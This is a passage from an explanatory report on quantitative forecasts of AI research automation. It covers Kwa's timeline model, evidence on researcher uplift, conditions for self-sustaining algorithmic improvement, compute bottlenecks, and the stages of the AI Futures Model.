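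Kwa's simulations give a similar date. The median for 99% automation is late 2032 in his note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of findings. In most simulations, algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035, and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Kwa calls this clearly transformative AI, although the model covers only AI research, not the rest of the economy. He puts little weight on the exact date because he hasn't thought much about the exact parameter values.

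The feedback contributes little. If AI's help with research stayed at its January 2026 level, the middle-value calculation would reach 99% only about nine months later than it does with feedback. Automation multiplies labour about 60-fold between 2026 and 2033, but labour's exponent, α, is about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so research becomes only 2.4 times as fast. Compute grows about 265-fold over the same period and has an exponent of 0.69, which makes research about 47 times as fast.

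One commenter on the note ran a more extreme version of this test, setting β so high that algorithms stopped improving. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045 through growth in compute alone. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the growth of compute and the shape of the automation curve, much less on AI speeding up its own development.

### Which inputs move the date

Kwa varied one input at a time while drawing the others from their ranges. Steeper diminishing returns (higher β) and slower automation (higher 1/v) both delayed 99% automation by a lot, while the other inputs had modest effects. The median date was 2034 with β at 0.9, and 2036 or later with 1/v above 3.6.

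Labour's share of research output has little effect on the date, although forecasters argue about it a lot. Kwa attributes this to rapid growth in both labour, through automation, and compute, through investment. In the middle-value calculation, human labour grows 12-fold by early 2033 and automation multiplies it by 60, so effective labour grows about 700-fold. Compute grows 265-fold. With that growth, raising labour's share from 0.12 to 0.35 increases research output in 2033 by only about a fifth. The share would matter much more if compute stopped growing.

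Kwa infers that any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. By a wall he means that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, no new architectures appear, and AI companies find nothing new to spend their resources on. He also argues that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and steep diminishing returns. But his test contradicts this, since a value of 1/v above 3.6 was enough by itself to give a later date. Such values have a probability of about 10% if his distribution for 1/v peaks in the middle, and they would be more likely under Rein's narrower range.

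### Cautious and less cautious assumptions

Kwa describes three of his assumptions as conservative, meaning that they should make the forecast later.

The automated fraction approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the equivalent curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI eventually automates every coding task. Kwa finds 105% somewhat arbitrary. Raising the ceiling to 105% in the hand calculation, with v unchanged, brings 99% automation forward by almost two years, from September 2031 to October 2029.

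Tasks also can't substitute for one another, so if AI can run experiments but can't choose them, extra experiments don't make up for poor choices. The AI Futures Model allows slight substitution, which would raise the labour speed-up at 99% automation from 100 to 1,000 if AI labour on the automated tasks were unlimited. Because α is so small, research would then be only about 1.6 times as fast as under Kwa's rule.

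The remaining cautious assumption is that nothing grows superexponentially on its own. Kwa leaves out the time horizon, partly because changing one assumption in the AI Futures Model, about how quickly the horizon's doubling time shrinks, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by about two decades.

Kwa says his forecast is earlier than the AI Futures Model's partly because he combines labour and compute with the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which a shortage of one never completely blocks progress. In the AI Futures Model, they are slight complements, because Lifland finds it implausible that infinite compute would give infinite progress. Kwa finds this less implausible. He guesses that developers with infinite compute could build superintelligence within weeks, and could then find algorithms that humans would need billions of years to find with today's compute. He adds that the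 ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period, too little for the choice of formula to matter much. Lifland replied that the ratio changes more in his own model, which allows full automation of coding, but he accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation for Kwa's.

The same commenter replaced Cobb-Douglas with a formula that allows bottlenecks, including the extreme case where the scarcer input alone determines research output. This moved the date by perhaps two years. The commenter had expected a much larger effect because economists usually consider such bottlenecks crucial. For example, the economists Jones and Tonetti model output as depending on many complementary tasks, and they calibrate the pace of automation on the past 70 years of the US economy. Kwa thinks the real disagreement is over whether AI research is much easier to automate than work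 in general. If it isn't, his automation curve is too steep, and changing how labour and compute combine would not correct that.

Another of Kwa's assumptions makes the forecast earlier, though he doesn't describe it that way. In his model, automated tasks never slow people down. In practice, people have to explain tasks and check the results, and Anthropic says that reviewing code has become a bottleneck. Suppose each automated task still takes a tenth of its original human time. At 99% automation, the labour speed-up is then about 9 instead of 100. The small labour exponent again reduces the effect on the forecast date, but a company that had automated 99% of its tasks in this sense would still need a lot of human work.

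### Why it doesn't forecast takeoff

The model stops being informative at about the point where takeoff begins. It treats research as a single pool of tasks, with no separate term for research taste. If an AI were far better than any human at choosing experiments, it could make more progress with the same labour and compute, but in Kwa's equations AI can only take over tasks and do them as well as humans do. He warns that if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his model predicts.

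The model also leaves out AI's effect on the wider economy, such as faster chip production, which Epoch AI's GATE model includes. Adding some of the other missing factors would slow takeoff. For example, Kwa's equations apply each algorithmic improvement to the best AI immediately, although a company usually has to train a new AI first. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its own model in summer 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in that model.

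### Lifland's objections

Eli Lifland welcomed a model that relied on uplift but thought it was "implausibly confident in 99% automation before 2040". Kwa agreed that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's output, and said he would need to build more simple models for cases where progress takes longer. He didn't think he should widen the ranges just to match his overall uncertainty, because a mismatch probably comes from factors the model leaves out. Users of the model therefore have to add that uncertainty separately. The spread of its results covers errors in the inputs, but not the chance that the automation curve has the wrong shape.

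Lifland also doubted that measuring uplift would narrow the forecast much more than measuring time horizons would. Kwa answered that even rough guesses about uplift are evidence against very late dates. If AI had automated 37.5% of research at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier, automation must be rising fairly steeply. He calculated that, at that slope, AI would reach 95% automation at a time horizon of 14 years, probably before 2045. By comparison, the AI Futures Model requires a time horizon of 125 years for an Automated Coder.

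This argument depends heavily on the figure for 2025, which nobody measured. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, a rise from 20% to 37.5% implies a 1/v of 2.9, close to the middle of Kwa's range. If the 2025 figure was 10% instead, 1/v is 1.5 and the hand calculation gives 99% automation almost three years sooner. Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about the size of uplift or the curve it follows. Kwa agreed that they needed better data, and both thought that using uplift directly could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026.

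Measuring uplift has turned out to be difficult, as Lifland expected. METR's second trial lost participants and tasks because developers didn't want to work without AI. Kwa had also suggested using transcripts of people working with coding agents. METR (2026) did this, using an AI judge to estimate how long tasks would take a person. In a check on only 34 samples, the judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates. Averaging over thousands of transcripts would largely cancel out random errors of that size, but not a consistent bias.

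Estimates of researcher uplift for spring 2026 ranged from 1.4 to 4, which corresponds to automating 29% to 75% of research. In the hand calculation, starting at one end of that range instead of the other moves the date by a little over two years. That is much less than the two-decade spread from the time-horizon assumption, so Kwa's approach narrows the forecast, provided that automation follows his curve.

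### Evidence since February 2026

Later estimates suggest a higher starting fraction. Kwa's July figure for researcher uplift at Anthropic, about 2.5, corresponds to 60% automation if used directly in the formula, a level the middle-value calculation doesn't reach until about January 2027. Restarting the simple hand calculation from 60% in May 2026 gives 99% automation in January 2031, eight months earlier than before.

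However, the July figure means that each researcher works 2.5 times as fast, while 1 ÷ (1 − f) multiplies the number of researchers, which speeds up research less. The AI Futures Model converts extra researchers into speed by taking a square root. By that rule, a 2.5-fold speedup is equivalent to having 6.25 times as many researchers, or 84% automation, and the date becomes August 2029. But 84% automation is hard to believe when Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research and development, and OpenAI's agents finish less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff give them. AI can also make people much faster at tasks it can't do alone, and 1 ÷ (1 − f) doesn't account for that.

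The pace of progress has also changed. Using Kwa's later figure for compute growth, threefold a year, makes the date from the hand calculation about four months earlier. The doubling in pace that METR found at Anthropic is a much larger change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

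Kwa's model can't produce an AI-driven speed-up that large from his inputs. With half of research automated and α at 0.35, its highest possible value, AI speeds up algorithmic progress only 1.27 times. Reaching Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7, which they drew from the assessment, would take 78% automation at that α, or 92% at the middle value. So either AI had automated far more research by autumn 2026 than Kwa assumed, or labour matters more than he assumed, or the 1.7 is too high, which is a real possibility because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds some support for a large effect, because it finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

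According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, which also favours a β in the lower part of Kwa's range and an earlier date. But a short period of fast progress is weak evidence about β, because the exponent has to hold across a thousandfold or larger gain in efficiency.

The best new evidence on v comes from comparing an older model with a newer one, as Kwa had proposed. In METR's fixed-task pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with one released four months earlier. If the older model's uplift was between 2 and 5, and effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, 1/v is between 0.9 and 1.2, which implies faster automation than any value in Kwa's range. If effective compute was growing at twice that exponential rate, 1/v is between 1.8 and 2.5, which still implies faster automation than the middle of Kwa's range.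 But the pilot tested only code optimisation, and the last few percent of research tasks probably depend much more on judgement, so these estimates of v are likely to make the predicted date for 99% automation too early.

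## Working out whether self-improvement would sustain itself

In Kwa's model, AI's growing help with research brought 99% automation forward by only about nine months, because most of the progress came from growth in chips and human labour. If that growth stopped, AI progress might slow down as good ideas became scarce, or AI might keep speeding up its own development. Feedback alone doesn't determine which would happen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that such feedback is not new, since better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback must be for acceleration to sustain itself, and made a first attempt to check whether it is that strong yet.

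### When ideas get harder to find

Their starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Yearly gain in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. As in Kwa's equation, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

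Percentage growth is the yearly gain divided by A. Suppose β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant. When efficiency has quadrupled, the yearly gain has only doubled, so percentage growth has halved. Adding researchers can offset this decline. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same is true in those fields, as long as AI doesn't help with the research.

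### Adding AI's help

AI's help creates a second route from efficiency to further improvements. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it:

Total elasticity = (1 − β) + a × b

- a is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.
- b is the elasticity of the yearly gain to AI capability.

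Suppose 1% more efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capability adds 0.3% to the yearly gain. Through this loop, 1% more efficiency adds 0.6% to the yearly gain. If β is 0.5, it also adds 0.5% directly, for a total of 1.1%. Growth would keep speeding up in this case, because the total elasticity is 1.1 and the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 1.

Kwa's model can't reach this threshold. In his model, AI helps only by taking over tasks from human researchers. Even with every parameter at the most favourable value in its range, the loop adds only 0.23, while the increasing difficulty of research subtracts 0.3. His forecast of 99% automation is therefore not evidence either way on whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips.

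### How strong the loop is now

To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort. If c is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, then b equals λ × c, and the condition becomes:

(λ ÷ β) × c × a > 1

The ratio λ ÷ β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. During steady growth, extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The paper assumes efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers and chips for experiments have also each roughly tripled per year, which gives a return of about 1.

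The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity, a, of 6.5. If better algorithms count the same as more compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds 4.5 points. With a return of 1, acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

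Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If uplift has since reached the fourfold level reported in Anthropic's staff survey, research effort has risen by about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold rise over those 16 points. The comparison is loose because the survey concerned Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

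Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are the most recent pair of models with survey results. To repeat the calculation for them (this arithmetic is not from the paper), we need the gap in their scores. By Todd's account, the gap is about six months of ordinary progress. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap is about 7 points. The last column of the table applies Redwood Research's labour exponent of 0.55, because making researchers faster doesn't give them more chips.

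| Comparison | Change in uplift | ECI points | Rise per point | Rise per point, with limited chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, staff survey | 1 to 4 | 16 | 9% | 5% |
| The same, with Greenblatt's estimate of uplift | 1 to 1.55 | 16 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, median for Opus 4.6 | 2 to 4 | About 7 | 10% | 6% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, mean for Opus 4.6 | 2.5 to 4 | About 7 | 7% | 4% |

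Every result is below 15%. Even if the survey is accurate, the recent pair would reach the threshold only if the gap between the models were 4.5 points or less. METR suspects that the fourfold figure is too high, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Differences between successive models are also hard to measure. Mythos 5.1 scored 162 on Anthropic's version of the index and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, but the confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 alone is almost 11 points wide.

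The return per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Amdahl's law gives one reason to expect this, since each further percentage point of automation adds more labour than the last. OpenAI's spending also suggests that AI labour has become more valuable. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

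Spending gives another way to estimate c. A sensible company spends more on the inputs that add more to research, so AI labour's share of the budget shows how much it contributes. From a 2023 study, Cunningham and colleagues infer that raising an AI's ECI by one point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. At 30%, AI labour would have to make up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At 15%, even a company that spent its whole budget on AI labour would fall just short. No company has published its share, and the 2023 study predates coding agents.

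The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper cites, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The survey figure of 9% would then be above the threshold, but the 5% figure, which allows for limited chips, would still be below it. Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose". It is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average to sustain itself from early 2025 to spring 2026, but not that it will stay too weak for another year.

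The trend in capabilities doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic found that its models after Mythos Preview had returned to the earlier rate of improvement, and interpreted Mythos Preview's jump as a one-time event. But METR's October assessment found the company's capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, which fits poorly with Anthropic's finding. Even a loop above the threshold could be hard to see at first, because with a total elasticity of 1.1, for example, growth speeds up by only 7% each time efficiency doubles.

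### If AI did all the research

A loop that is too weak today could become strong enough once AI does all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a short version of the mathematics. When AIs do all the work, research labour is the available computing power multiplied by efficiency, because more efficient AI lets the same chips run more copies. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

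Yearly gain in A = compute^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With compute fixed, the exponent on A is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so the return to research only has to exceed 1 for self-improvement to sustain itself. At the survey figure of 9% per point, doubling efficiency now raises research effort by about 48%. Under full automation, the same doubling would raise research effort by 100%.

Eth and Davidson put the return between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this with a new estimate and with earlier ones by Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

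| Estimate | Field | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it.

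Tadepalli also objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. If only the work per chip improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only the share of tasks grows, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Each kind of improvement therefore needs its own return above 1.

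Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for the work per chip and 3.45 for the share of tasks. In a simulation that drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Better data on efficiency would help most, since uncertainty about growth in efficiency accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

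The 3.45 looks too high. It comes from METR's time horizons, assuming that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. With horizons growing tenfold a year, the human share would shrink by 95% in a year. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agents failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff give them. If the true return is much lower, the tasks AI can't do may be as serious an obstacle as efficiency.

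An explosion in these equations means that efficiency reaches infinity at a definite date, which nobody expects to happen. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without doing this, such as when the yearly gain is proportional to A × log A. He also points out that each round of improvement takes time. If developers need at least a month to train and test each new AI, progress comes in monthly steps, and efficiency can't become infinite in finite time however large the steps are. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when developers could no longer shorten these rounds.

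*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit. It measures feedback with a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the loop with the rate at which research gets harder. When companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry as a whole can be above the threshold even if every company is below it. Estimates based only on Anthropic could therefore understate the feedback.

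### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

The condition for full automation assumes that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as much research effort, even with no more chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what happens without that assumption. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute:

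| Relation between labour and compute | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | A return to research above 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ equal to 1) | A return above 1.8, if labour's exponent is 0.55 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Ideas that get easier to find as research advances |

Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is the only central estimate in the earlier table that exceeds 1.8. Whitfill and Wu consider the requirement for complements fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

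Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff and a company responds by using more than 10% more compute per employee, it is treating the two as substitutes. They therefore compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using 27 yearly observations. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace compute.

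They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so when those models become ten times larger, each experiment takes ten times as much compute. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

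The two results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. This suggests that compute and labor are substitutes if the relevant research input is compute itself, but complements if it is frontier-sized experiments.

The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and it did. But their data on research compute are weak. They took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. Once the calculation allows for training compute, research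 compute has no variation of its own, and the estimate depends entirely on headcounts, which include product and operations staff.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of 9 instead of one third. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. If the ratio had always been 9, Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ would not change, because a constant multiplier has no effect on them. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

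More recent work hasn't narrowed the range much. Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a central value for substitution between research tasks, but takes it from GATE, a model of the whole economy, and allows values from 0 to 0.83. In a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill called for experimental evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, at lower cost, varying only the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

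Doubling labour raises output by nearly the same amount whether the inputs are complements or substitutes, so small experiments would have trouble detecting the difference. Ordinary variation between teams could easily hide it, while a tenfold increase in labour would make it much clearer. A company couldn't hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but it could give some teams ten times as much AI labour.

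The main reply to the compute objection is that AI researchers would adapt to scarce chips. With abundant labour, they could design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones, or work on problems that need less compute. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a term for how well researchers can predict the results of a large experiment from a small one. The bottleneck remains if that skill stays constant, but if it improves along with AI, researchers can learn more and more from the same chips.

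Some evidence counts against the reply. Anthropic's agents found methods for supervising stronger AIs that worked on small models but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale ones. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on people continued to produce gains. Both results concern 2026 agents, and better ones might choose experiments far more skilfully. The supply of chips would probably still slow research at some point, but it is unknown whether efficiency would double three times or thirty times first.

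### Gains that need large training runs or more data

Chips could also limit progress by limiting the size of the final training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

Capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

Here T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Efficiency could then grow explosively while AI stopped improving. This would also undermine the calibration, because the elasticity of 6.5 comes from differences in training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect.

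A more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's result is that companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed number of chips. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for them. Academic laboratories already do some of this work, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

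A shortage of data might also slow progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better-filtered web text and material for later training. A company can gain from filtering out bad text only once, but AI may be able to produce large quantities of other data, such as automatically scored practice tasks. In an earlier study, however, Ho and colleagues concluded that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further. If so, better algorithms would themselves relieve the shortage.

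### Growth spurts and narrow gains

AI research could also accelerate for a while and then stall, because AI improves some parts of the process much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts and consider them likely. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 10 times as efficient makes the whole process 1.82 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain to only 1.98 times, and no further improvement to that step can raise it above 2.

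Some parts of the process also have natural limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. This matters for forecasting because AI currently helps most with this sort of optimisation, where results are easy to check. New model architectures may leave much more room for improvement, but testing them takes a lot of compute. A few months of rapid gains from faster code would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last. It would be stronger evidence if AI were speeding up the slowest parts of the process.

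AI could also become far better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work, because the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration would probably spread to other subjects where answers are easy to check, including mathematics and much of programming, before messier work. Economic growth might barely change in the meantime.

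METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in Anthropic's system card, show a gap of this kind within research itself. The model did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models on a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, though METR thought the company might have trained it for similar tasks. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that real AI research depends more on foresight and judgement than such optimisation tests do. If so, speeding up only narrow tasks could leave too few good research directions to pursue. It might also lead to a discovery with wider effects, such as a method that lets AI learn new skills from very few examples.

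### Feedback through investment

The analysis so far has held computing power fixed, but more capable AI earns money that can pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add two feedback loops to the condition. In one, revenue pays for larger training runs, which improve AI directly. In the other, it pays for research compute, which leads to better algorithms. The strengths of the loops add together, so acceleration can sustain itself even if no single loop is strong enough.

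A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how much this could matter. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the leading ECI score has risen 14 points a year. If better AI caused all of that growth and companies spent the extra revenue on chips, the calculation gives:

| Route | Strength |
|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up research (fourfold survey uplift, with limited chips) | 0.31 |
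| Revenue pays for larger training runs | 0.51 |
| Revenue pays for research compute | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.05 |

The total is just above the threshold of 1, although AI's help with research contributes less than a third of it. With Greenblatt's lower estimate of uplift, the total falls to 0.84. But if revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points, as the AI Futures Project found for the leading developer, the route through larger training runs has a strength of about 1 by itself. All these figures are probably too high, because some revenue growth comes from more people adopting existing AI. Most of the money the companies have spent so far has also come from investors rather than customers, and investors could stop providing it.

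*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, AI also helps design chips, research other technologies and produce ordinary goods, and society reinvests part of the extra output in more AI. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of final goods, because hardware research has historically met less steeply diminishing returns.

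The 13% depends on the Cobb-Douglas formula, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only humans can do. Davidson and colleagues believe that such bottlenecks matter, though automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. They also write that growth just above the threshold could take many decades to become extreme. But in one illustrative calculation without bottlenecks, full automation of software research and a small amount of automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

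Investment loops are slower than software loops because they require building chips, power plants and data centres. Local opposition cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Computing power also can't keep tripling every year for long unless the economy grows much faster, because spending on it would eventually take up an impossible share of national income. A company whose software loop is slightly too weak to sustain itself could therefore see progress accelerate for several years while investment lasts, then slow down when money or electricity runs short.

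## Simulating AI progress in detail

Whether AI research speeds up or stalls depends on chip supply, staff numbers, how much of the coding AI can do, and how well people or AIs choose experiments. These change together, and a detailed timeline model tracks each one separately. It calculates how much research a company does in a short period and how much that improves its algorithms, then repeats the calculation with the improved AI.

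The most developed example is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026. It simulates the leading AI company. The forecasters set how fast the company's computing power and human workforce will grow, and the model calculates the rest.

### One step of the simulation

The company splits its computing power in fixed proportions between training new AIs, running experiments and running AI coders. Five equations then lead to the next step:

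Coding speed = (coding labour)^0.5

Experiment rate = [a × (experiment compute^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (coding speed)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Research effort = experiment rate × research taste

Yearly gain in S = research effort × S^(1−β)

Effective compute = training compute × S

S is algorithmic efficiency, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and a sets the relative importance of compute and coding. The experiment rate uses the CES formula with a median ρ of −0.155, which makes compute and coding slight complements. The new level of effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its research taste is, and the next step starts from those values.

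The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages according to which work AI has already taken over, and the same equations apply in all three.

### Automating coding

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The model splits coding into many tasks, and AI becomes able to do each one at a particular level of effective compute. Beyond that level, AI keeps getting more efficient at the task. The model assigns human and AI coders to tasks to maximize output, and extra work on one task only slightly makes up for a shortage on another.

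The stage ends with the Automated Coder. To reach this milestone in the model, AIs working alone on 5% of the company's compute must be as productive at coding as the company's human coders would be without any AI.

How much this speeds up research depends on how much experiments depend on chips, and the forecasters are very unsure about that. Their 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. In a hand calculation (not the group's) that takes 20 as the middle value, making coding 10 times as fast makes experiments only 2.1 times as fast, and making it 100 times as fast makes them 3.9 times as fast.

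### Automating research taste

Once coding is automated, the company is short of compute for experiments, so its choice of experiments matters more. The model represents research taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In the December version, the best researcher in a thousand got 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves steadily with effective compute, and AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own.

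The benefit is small at first, because AI begins by replacing the weakest researchers. Applying the December figures by hand gives:

| AI's research taste | Company's average taste, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|
| Equal to the median researcher | 1.12 times |
| Better than 84% of researchers | 1.46 times |
| Better than 98% of researchers | 2.14 times |
| Equal to the best in a thousand | 3.4 times |

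So an AI whose judgement matches a typical researcher's adds about as much as a small improvement in hiring, and most of the gain comes from the last improvements in judgement during this stage. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which must choose experiments as well as the company would if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one, using 1% of the company's compute.

How long this stage lasts depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automated, and on how fast that taste improves afterwards. A model with only one kind of research task, like Kwa's, can't represent either factor.

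### When better taste alone is enough

In the third stage, humans no longer contribute. The AI Futures Project's simulation runs range from a takeoff lasting a few months to an acceleration that fades until the company gets more chips.

The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which progress keeps accelerating through better research taste alone, with no extra compute and no better coding. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies taste by 2^m. With everything else fixed, the yearly gain in efficiency is then proportional to S^(1−β+m), so percentage growth speeds up if m is greater than β. This is the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with research taste as the only route by which AI helps. Each doubling of taste takes this many times as long as the one before:

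Ratio of successive doubling times = 2^(β/m − 1)

Eli Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. With these values, each doubling takes about 1.21 times as long as the last, so taste alone can't sustain the acceleration. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% each one took less than 0.7 times as long as the last.

Small changes in the guesses are enough to reverse the result. In the August update, the AI Futures Project gave new values for how fast AI's taste improves and for the gap between the best and the median researcher. This table works out roughly what they imply if β stays at 0.315:

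| Forecaster | Rate at which AI's taste improves (model's units) | Best researcher relative to median | Ratio of successive doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

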